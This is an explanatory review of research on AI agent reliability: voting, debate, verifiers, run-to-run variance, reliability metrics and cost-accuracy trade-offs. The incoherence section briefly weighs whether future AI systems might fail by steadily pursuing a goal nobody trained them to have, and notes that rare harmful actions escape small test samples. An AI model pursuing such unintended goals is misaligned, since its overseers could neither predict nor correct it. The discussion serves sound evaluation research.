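A fixed number of reasoning tokens can go to one long attempt or to a vote among several short ones. In Anchan and Sen's model, more reasoning lowers a single attempt's failure rate only to a certain floor, and more votes lower the failure rate only to a floor set by the failures that the attempts share. With enough tokens, the option with the lower floor fails less often.

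In an invented example, a short attempt fails 16.1% of the time, and unlimited reasoning would reduce this to a floor of 8%. If the attempts all share one outcome with probability $\rho$, the floor for voting is a failure rate of $\rho \times 16.1\%$. With a large enough budget, voting therefore fails less often than longer reasoning if $\rho$ is below about 0.5. At $\rho = 0.2$, voting is already ahead with three attempts, failing 8.8% of the time compared with 9.1% for one attempt with three times the budget. Applying this comparison to a real task would require measuring both floors.

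Experiments have given mixed results on whether debating agents do better than a single agent. In Tran and Kiela's tests, a single agent matched or beat debating agents at most token limits. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that debate beat one long chain of reasoning when both generated the same number of tokens. It also finds that simple voting does at least as well as debate, which suggests that voting would beat the long chain too. But the paper includes older models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2, which may gain little from a longer chain of reasoning. A model trained to reason at length could gain more.

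### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success for voting. Its task is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. According to the paper, models that write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks.

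Each move went to a new agent, which was a single completion from gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, without tools. The prompt contained the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. The agent answered with its move and the resulting positions, which went into the next agent's prompt.

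For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out malformed answers and those longer than 750 tokens. If each remaining answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer reaches a lead of $k$ votes first with probability

$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

When an answer must lead by a set number of votes to win, raising that lead by one vote multiplies the odds in favor of the right answer by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a single vote is correct. The model's error rate was about one in a thousand, so this factor is about 999. Without voting, the chance of completing $L$ steps without an error is $p^L$, which is practically zero for a million steps. With voting, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run for a required lead of two and 99.9%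 for a lead of three.

The actual run had no errors. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Even if every answer had been as short as the paper's shortest sample (256 tokens), the model would have written about 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing this small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The required votes per step grow only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a longer puzzle wouldn't need many more votes per move.

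The errors were not completely independent. In a trial, the researchers ran the same 10,000 random steps twice, and no step failed both times. This is weak evidence of independence, because an error rate of one in a thousand produces only about ten errors per run, and even with a correlation of 0.1, only about one step would be expected to fail twice. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two that independence predicts, and one step took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers published for that step, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2.

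Throwing out suspicious answers reduced these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. The format check looked for missing brackets, but it also rejected any answer in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice, so it was partly a verifier designed for this puzzle.

### Which tasks allow this?

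Towers of Hanoi suits this design unusually well. Almost no information is lost in handoffs, and each move has one correct answer, so a program can check whether proposed moves match exactly. Two good summaries of a report will almost never match word for word, so voting on them would require another model to judge whether they mean the same thing.

Small steps also keep the vote affordable. If each agent made many moves, two votes would count as the same answer only if their whole sequences matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with an error rate of one in a thousand, the run would cost 2.7 times as much if each agent made 1,000 moves, and about 22,000 times as much if each made 10,000.

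For voting to work, the right answer also has to be the most likely one at every step. If the model had misread the disks more often than not at just one of the million steps, the vote would probably have chosen the wrong move and ruined the run, and more votes would have made that failure more likely. A research or programming project is likely to contain at least one such step, for example an ambiguous requirement that most copies of the model misinterpret in the same way.

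Finally, the agents already had a correct strategy. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), by the Cognizant lab that built the system, describes its focus as the flawless execution of a known plan. Voting at every step can't repair a bad plan, and for many tasks most of the difficulty is in finding a good one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle.

In one experiment, agents voted on how to divide the task as well as on the answers. They multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right, better than a single agent. This is encouraging, but multiplication has short answers that are easy to compare.

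### Does debate add anything to a vote?

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. To separate the effect of discussion from that of voting, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote among five agents before any discussion with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks when every agent reads every other agent's answer.

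| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored highest with both models, although two rounds of debate require three times as many answers. With Qwen, voting's lead came entirely from simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still led when arithmetic was excluded, 69.7% to 67.2%.

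Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. They represent an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds them to its counts. On average, three of the five are right, which gives

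$$\frac{6+3}{10+5} = 60\%$$

If four are right, its belief rises to 67%, and if only one is right, it falls to 47%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it stays at 60%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale, and the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t} \mid \text{beliefs at } t-1] = p_{t-1}$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$.

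The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments behind them. This excludes the main reason for holding a debate, which is that correct arguments may be more persuasive than wrong ones and so can raise belief in the right answer. Only experiments can show whether the assumption is realistic. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of individual agents hardly changed from round to round, which suggests that the assumption is realistic for these small models.

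Debate can make a vote less effective. Reading each other's answers makes the agents more alike, so their errors become more correlated even if each agent is as accurate as before. This probably explains much of Qwen's drop on arithmetic. One agent got 81% right and a vote of five independent agents got 99%, but the same five got only 67% after several rounds of debate.

Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%. This version requires knowing the right answers in advance, so it shows how much a debate could gain from a perfect verifier. A practical version, in which agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time, reached 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

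Other studies that control for the amount of computing mostly agree. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three small-model agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent samples. Debate beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points on three benchmarks, but it did no better than the vote, and on one set of questions it did 2.3 points worse. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did only slightly better than voting on average, because losses on some questions offset gains on others.

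In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate between agents lowered accuracy on GSM-Hard, a maths benchmark. Ministral-3-8B got 24.7% right alone and 20.7% after debate, but 48.3% when the agents revised their answers without seeing one another's. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens.

The case for debate is stronger when the agents differ. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams that mixed models overturned 63.7% of wrong majority answers from the opening round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. When Choi and colleagues gave their agents different professional roles, debate beat voting by about 2 points on medical questions but did worse on maths. All of these experiments used short-answer questions and mostly small models, so they provide little evidence about long projects in which agents have different information to share.

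### How good does a checker have to be?

A verifier can be useful even when it sees only one attempt, because it can send a bad result back. Suppose an attempt fails with probability $e$ and the verifier catches a share $q$ of failures. If each rejected result gets one retry that is as good as the original attempt, there are two ways to end up with a wrong result. Either the verifier misses the error, or it catches the error and the retry fails too. The failure rate becomes

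$$e(1-q) + qe^2$$

With $e = 10\%$ and $q = 80\%$, this is 2% + 0.8% = 2.8%. The effect is much greater over many steps. If an agent fails on 1% of steps, checking each step this way would raise its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 81%.

Anchan and Sen add that the verifier may misunderstand the task in the same way as the model that did the work. If this happens half the time, the verifier effectively catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, and the failure rate is 6.4%. They also note that a retry may be more likely to fail than the first attempt, since a failure suggests that the task is hard. If retries fail half the time, the failure rate is 6% even if $q$ is still 80%.

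The formula also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct result. If it wrongly rejects a share $f$ of correct results, and each of these gets a retry that may fail, the failure rate becomes

$$e - e(1-e)(q-f)$$

With $f = 20\%$, the 2.8% rises to 4.6%. If $q$ equals $f$, the verifier rejects right and wrong results at the same rate, and checking achieves nothing. This is why the missing false-alarm rate for Cognition's reviewing agent matters.

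Adding checkers has the same problem as adding voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges share many errors, and that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Several approvals may therefore provide little more evidence than one. A simple majority may also be the wrong rule if accepting a bad result is much worse than rejecting a good one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models to work out how many approvals to require, depending on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often the models err together.

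### Checking one's own work

Having an agent check its own work takes the fewest resources, but its context already contains the reasoning that led to any mistake. Anchan and Sen cite research since Huang and colleagues showing that a model asked to reconsider the same evidence in the same context tends to repeat its error. *Think More or Read More?*, however, finds that some models of middling ability improve when they revise their own answers, though the gains are small for the extra tokens. The 48.3% figure on GSM-Hard looks much better, but it also includes the benefit of combining several agents' answers.

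A fresh copy of the model doesn't see that earlier reasoning, so it might be less likely to repeat the mistake. Yan's report that Cognition's reviewing agent works best without the coding agent's context supports this idea, but Yan doesn't publish a controlled comparison. Anchan and Sen call the idea plausible but not established. Researchers could test it by giving the original agent and a fresh copy the same checking prompt and the same results to check, then comparing how many errors and false alarms each produces. A fresh copy still has the same weights, so it may share errors that come from training.

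An external test can add information that neither copy of the model has. For example, a compiler can show that a program doesn't build. The model's misconceptions don't affect such a test unless the model wrote it, but the test can only catch errors in what it covers. The port of Bun passed every test, yet some users still ran into a limit on stored filenames that was lower than the original's.

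## How much do results differ from run to run?

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even with the same model, prompt and tools. Its overall score on a large benchmark usually changes by only a point or two between runs, but its results on individual tasks vary much more.

### Where the variation comes from

Runs still differ at temperature 0, which should remove sampling, the most obvious source of variation. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 from left to right, but 0.6 if the computer adds the last two numbers first. A server that processes many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests arrive at once. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs.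 *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier work that traces the problem to rounding, hardware and the number of requests in a batch.

Tools and environments also make results vary. A search engine may return different pages on different days, and a website may respond slowly or refuse a request. The harness determines how these problems affect the result. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, counted any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure.

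In some benchmarks, a model plays the user. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve images and tools. GPT-5.4 played a user who might change plans or give wrong details. Another model judged that this simulated user misbehaved in 33 tasks with one agent and in 72 with another. These counts are rough, though. In 100 conversations that a person checked, the judging model caught only 4 of the simulated user's 10 failures and wrongly flagged 17 of the 90 good conversations.

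Grading also varies from run to run. When Ma and colleagues had a model grade the same finished work three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for one agent and 0.79 for another. Switching to a different grader had a much larger effect: Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded it and 58.5% when Qwen 3.5 did. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so comparing agents scored by the same grader is safer than comparing scores from different graders.

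### From one different word to a different result

Once two runs differ by one token, the model has a different context in each, which changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-32B, running at temperature 0, had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The model then planned to search for the class in one run and to check Django's source code in the other.

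In the first run, the agent searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place and caused a syntax error. In the second run, the agent searched a whole directory, read the code more carefully and fixed the problem.

Most pairs of runs diverge even earlier. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming, the median first difference came at the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. An agent has hardly had time to use a tool by the 56th token, so the differences at temperature 0 probably start in the model's server, not in the environment.

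At temperature 1, two runs will almost inevitably use different words within a few tokens, but many of these early differences probably don't affect the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because small differences have more time to grow, but they don't compare short tasks with long ones. A better test would restart runs from several points and measure how often the continuations from each point succeed, much as Guan and colleagues did with reasoning traces. This would show when the runs' chances of success start to differ.

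### Ten attempts at 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings into 12 configurations, and ran each configuration ten times on every task. This produced 60,000 runs, with about 31 tool calls each. Most papers report a single sweep, meaning one attempt at all 500 tasks.

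Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation between sweeps in brackets.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
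| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier in any of the six pairs. Some of the standard deviations went up, but ten sweeps estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the individual increases are weak evidence of a real change. DeepSWE-preview's accuracy also fell by 11 to 15 points at temperature 0.

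The exact figures may not apply to current products. All three models are well behind today's best, and many products shorten or summarise the agent's history, which neither harness did. An agent that succeeds on nearly every task also has results that can vary less between runs.

### Is the spread smaller on other benchmarks?

Ma and colleagues repeated their whole benchmark three times with two agents. The standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi K2.6. The standard deviations in the bug-fixing study were similar, at 0.7 to 1.8 points. That study's larger figures, 2.2 to 6.0 points, are the gaps between the best and worst of ten sweeps.

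Three repetitions also give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi's standard deviation is about 0.4 to 4.4 points. Its estimate for complete repetitions (0.70) is even lower than its estimate for regrading the same work (0.79), although a complete repetition includes the grader's variation. With 258 tasks instead of 500, the spread should be about 40% larger if the agents are equally consistent. Ma and colleagues reasonably say that noise this small wouldn't change their broad ranking, but their data don't show that these agents are more consistent than the ones that fixed bugs.

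### Why an average hides reliability

A benchmark's usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both have a pass@1 of 90%. But the chance that eight attempts at the same task all succeed, known as pass^8, is very different:

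$$0.9^8 \approx 43\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 1^8 + 0.1 \times 0^8 = 90\%$$

The second agent is much easier to work with, because a user can find out which tasks it fails and do those another way, while the first agent might fail tomorrow on a task it completed today. But retries help only the first agent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, called pass@8, is almost 100% for the first agent and still 90% for the second.

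To estimate these figures, researchers run each task $m$ times and count the successes $c$. The task's contributions are

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts at a task, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only successes. The task therefore scores 21/252, or about 8%, on pass^5. It scores 100% on pass@5, because any five attempts include at least two successes.

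Real agents fall between the two extremes. The table compares DeepSWE-preview's results in the R2E-Gym harness with what the same average would imply in each extreme case.

| | All five succeed | One attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every task | 0.5% | 34.4% | 88% |
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Every task always succeeds or always fails | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

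Devstral-2 was more consistent in the nano-agent harness, where it solved 49.1% of tasks in all five attempts, 63.5% in a single attempt and 76.2% in at least one of five. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that stronger models find more consistent solutions. But in the R2E-Gym harness at temperature 0, the same model had the largest gap of all between pass@1 and pass@5 (24.9 points), so consistency depends on the harness as well as the model.

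### Intraclass correlation

Researchers in medicine and psychology use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree. Mustahsan and colleagues apply it to agents, with tasks in place of people. The variation in a set of results has two parts: $\sigma_b^2$, which comes from differences between tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$, which comes from differences between attempts at the same task. The ICC is the share that comes from the tasks:

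$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its results on that task have a variance of $p(1-p)$, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of this variance over all tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has an ICC of 0, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks. The ICC is 1 if the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, because repeated attempts at the same task always have the same result.

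Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 GAIA questions and on 50 FRAMES questions. GAIA has three levels of difficulty. The disagreement columns give the chance that two attempts at the same question have different outcomes, calculated from the published figures as $2\sigma_w^2$.

| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-4o disagreement | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC | GPT-5 disagreement |
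|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA, level 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA, level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's results change between attempts at the same question twice as often as GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent because its ICC is twice as high. GPT-4o fails nearly every time, so two attempts usually agree, and its ICC is low mainly because almost all the questions are too hard for it. The paper notes that a low ICC can mean that the tasks don't differ enough in difficulty. The disagreement rate between attempts is more useful than ICC for predicting whether an agent will get the same result tomorrow.

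Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This seems too strict, because a real improvement can lower the ICC. This happens, for example, if an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, and an update lets it solve some of the failed tasks half the time.

With few attempts per task, this method overestimates the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. Some tasks look easy or hard only because of luck, and the method includes these chance differences in the variation between tasks.

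This split explains why benchmark scores vary less than results on single tasks. If tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a score over $N$ tasks is $\sqrt{\sigma_w^2/N}$. DeepSWE-preview's score in the R2E-Gym harness had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks, so $\sigma_w^2$ is about 0.11. Two attempts at the same task would therefore have different outcomes about one time in five.

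### Do agents fail the same way each time?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether an agent that makes a mistake tends to make the same mistake again. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. Their method splits a model's error on each question into bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

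$$\text{error}_i = \text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

For example, suppose an agent's code passes a certain test with probability $p$, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared distance from a perfect score is $1-p$, which splits into a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Dividing the variance by the total gives an incoherence of $p$. Over many tests, incoherence is the chance that the agent would pass a test it has just failed if it tried again. If the agent fails the same tests every time, its incoherence is 0.

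With multiple-choice questions, it also matters which wrong answers the model gives. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0. If it picks the right option half the time and one particular wrong option the other half, its incoherence is 0.5 when measured with squared errors. The main results for these questions use a different measure of error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(y,f)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(y\,\|\,\bar f\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

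Here $y$ is the right answer, $f$ is the set of probabilities the model gives the options in one attempt, and $\bar f$ is a kind of average of $f$ over all attempts. CE is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with squared errors.

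The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software bugs from SWE-bench and questionnaires about safety-related attitudes. The models usually attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt changed between attempts, so part of the variance in those results comes from the prompt.

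The clearest finding is that errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held when the researchers grouped questions by the average length of their attempts, and when they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

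### The dispute over incoherence

Critics object that incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. A model that makes one random mistake in a million attempts has an incoherence of nearly 1, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. Incoherence can also rise because a model improves. With pass-or-fail results, incoherence equals the average success rate times $(1-\text{ICC})$. On the hardest GAIA questions, this formula gives about 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is right far more often.

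Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post about the paper after such criticism. They say they chose a ratio on purpose, to separate the kind of error from its frequency, and that total error falls as models grow. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a model can be "more incoherent" in the paper's sense without being less reliable.

Another objection is that hard questions may cause both long reasoning and scattered answers. Difficulty doesn't automatically scatter answers, since an agent that fails a hard test every time has an incoherence of 0. The researchers address the objection by comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. But confusion could still explain both the length and the scattered answers, as it could in Gema and colleagues' tests without a set budget. Some questions may also have several wrong answers that only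 a long argument can make plausible.

Setting a larger reasoning budget is a better test of cause and effect, and in the paper's experiments this slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore a useful sign that an answer might change on another attempt, but there is little evidence that reasoning longer makes errors more random.

Critics also say that incoherence combines failures with different causes. An agent might forget an instruction from much earlier in its context, act without looking up a fact it could have found with one tool call, or resolve a conflict between two rules differently each time. All three would raise the variance, but they need different remedies. Repeating the instruction just before the decision could test for the first, and prompting the agent to gather more information could test for the second. Hägele and colleagues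 acknowledge that they did not investigate mechanisms, and they call studying complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings an important open problem.

The most disputed claim comes from a post by Hägele and colleagues, who take their results as some evidence about how future AI systems will fail. They suggest that such failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to have. The evidence is weak. Most of the tasks had a clear right answer, and the researchers believe the models' training goals were not badly specified for these tasks, so a consistently wrong goal had little chance to appear. About 30 attempts per question would also be too few to catch most rare harmful actions, which a later section discusses.

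### How many runs does it take to detect a two-point gain?

If two equally good agents each run a benchmark once, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points. The scores would differ by two points or more about a third of the time by chance alone.

Repeating the sweeps reduces this noise, but it doesn't show how the agents would do on other tasks. If someone tests $n$ tasks $T$ times each, the variance of the average score as an estimate for all tasks of that kind is

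$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

With a fixed total of $nT$ runs, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as $n$ grows, so it is better to add new tasks before repeating old ones. In a 400-run example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where tasks differ five times as much as attempts do, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each. Once every available task is in use, repetition is the only way to reduce the noise further.

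Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many sweeps each agent needs for a comparison on a fixed set of tasks. With $n$ now the number of sweeps per agent, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between sweeps and $\Delta$ the true difference between the agents,

$$n \geq \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good agents to 5%, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a two-point gain and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments,

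$$n \geq \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1.5^2}{2^2} \approx 8.8$$

Each agent therefore needs nine sweeps, which on SWE-bench Verified means 4,500 runs per agent. The formula assumes the standard deviation is known, and estimating it from the same sweeps raises the number to about ten. The number also depends heavily on the standard deviation itself. Two sweeps are enough at 0.7 points, the lowest Bjarnason and colleagues measured, while 13 are needed at 1.8 points, the highest. Detecting a one-point gain at the median standard deviation takes 36 sweeps per agent, because halving the difference quadruples the number of sweeps.

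## What does extra accuracy cost?

Longer reasoning, larger teams, votes and checks all use more computing. Whether the extra accuracy is worth it depends on which resource the user wants to save and how much damage a wrong answer would do.

### Tokens, money, time and checking

Token counts measure how much text the models read and write, but the bill also depends on the price per token. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) used price lists from September 2025, when a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same input text could therefore cost 150 times as much to process with Opus 4.1 as with Flash.

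Elapsed time depends on which steps have to wait for others. If three subagents need 4, 5 and 20 minutes, they take 29 minutes one after another and 20 in parallel, and the orchestrator may have to wait for the slowest to finish. The number of model calls isn't a reliable guide to time or tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) compared agent teams on small web applications. A team with a central coordinator made a third fewer calls than MetaGPT, an older team framework, but used four times as many tokens and almost six times as much time. It also completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT.

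People may also have to check the result, which can take more work than producing it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a project in which thirty expert referees judged 39 mathematical proofs by AI systems, with two or three referees per proof. That makes between 78 and 117 reviews, and every new system needs a new round. Lean can check proofs instead, but someone must first write them in its formal language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme case, an 18-page proof whose formal version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

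### The cost-accuracy frontier

Most agents are poor choices because another agent is both cheaper and more accurate. On a graph of accuracy against cost, the remaining agents form the cost-accuracy frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea to agent evaluation.

Their version of the frontier also includes mixtures of agents. If one agent costs $1 per task and succeeds 60% of the time, and another costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time, a user who tosses a coin to choose between them for each task pays $3 on average and gets a 70% success rate. An agent that costs $3 and succeeds 65% of the time is therefore not on the frontier, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate.

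The 2024 study compared three elaborate agent designs with very simple ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple design, "warming", ran the model again if its code failed the example tests, up to five times, and raised the temperature each time. With GPT-4, none of the elaborate designs was significantly more accurate than warming. Two of them, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more.

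The models are now old, the problems were easy, and retrying depends on tests that show when an attempt has failed. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that elaborate designs might help with harder programming. But their point about method still holds. Because plain retrying raises accuracy, a higher score doesn't show that a design is better unless the comparison controls for cost.

"AI Agents That Matter" also separates the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of running it on each task. An automatic search for cheaper prompts cut the variable cost of a question-answering system by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

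The Holistic Agent Leaderboard applies the same approach to nine models and nine benchmarks. Its first 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) adds that even when higher effort solves more tasks overall, it costs more than necessary on tasks that lower effort already solves, and it can fail some of them.

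### Is the expensive agent really better?

A frontier drawn from one set of scores looks more precise than it is. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's records, including 34 runs on the same 48 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. The most accurate run cost $170.78, and a run that cost $34.16 fixed seven fewer bugs, a gap of 14.6 points. If that gap is real, each additional bug fixed cost about $19.50, while the most accurate run cost an average of only $3.56 per attempt.

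The data can't show whether the gap is real. The relevant test looks only at the tasks on which one run succeeded and the other failed. If there are $m$ such tasks and the same run wins all of them, the probability of a split at least that one-sided between equally good agents is

$$p = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

This falls below 5% only when $m$ is at least six, so a gap smaller than 12.5 points can't be significant at that level with 48 tasks. Usually each run also solves some tasks that the other fails, and then the gap must be larger. For example, if one run solves nine tasks that the other fails, and fails two that the other solves, $p = 0.065$. Comparing every pair among 34 runs requires a still larger gap, because some large gaps will appear by chance.

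Across seven benchmarks, the data couldn't establish which agent was more accurate in 27 of the 35 steps from one agent on the frontier to the next more expensive one. The difference could still be large, since on the bug-fixing tasks the data ruled out a gap of more than ten points for only 4.8% of pairs. That is a reason to test the cheaper agent on more tasks before paying five times as much, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good.

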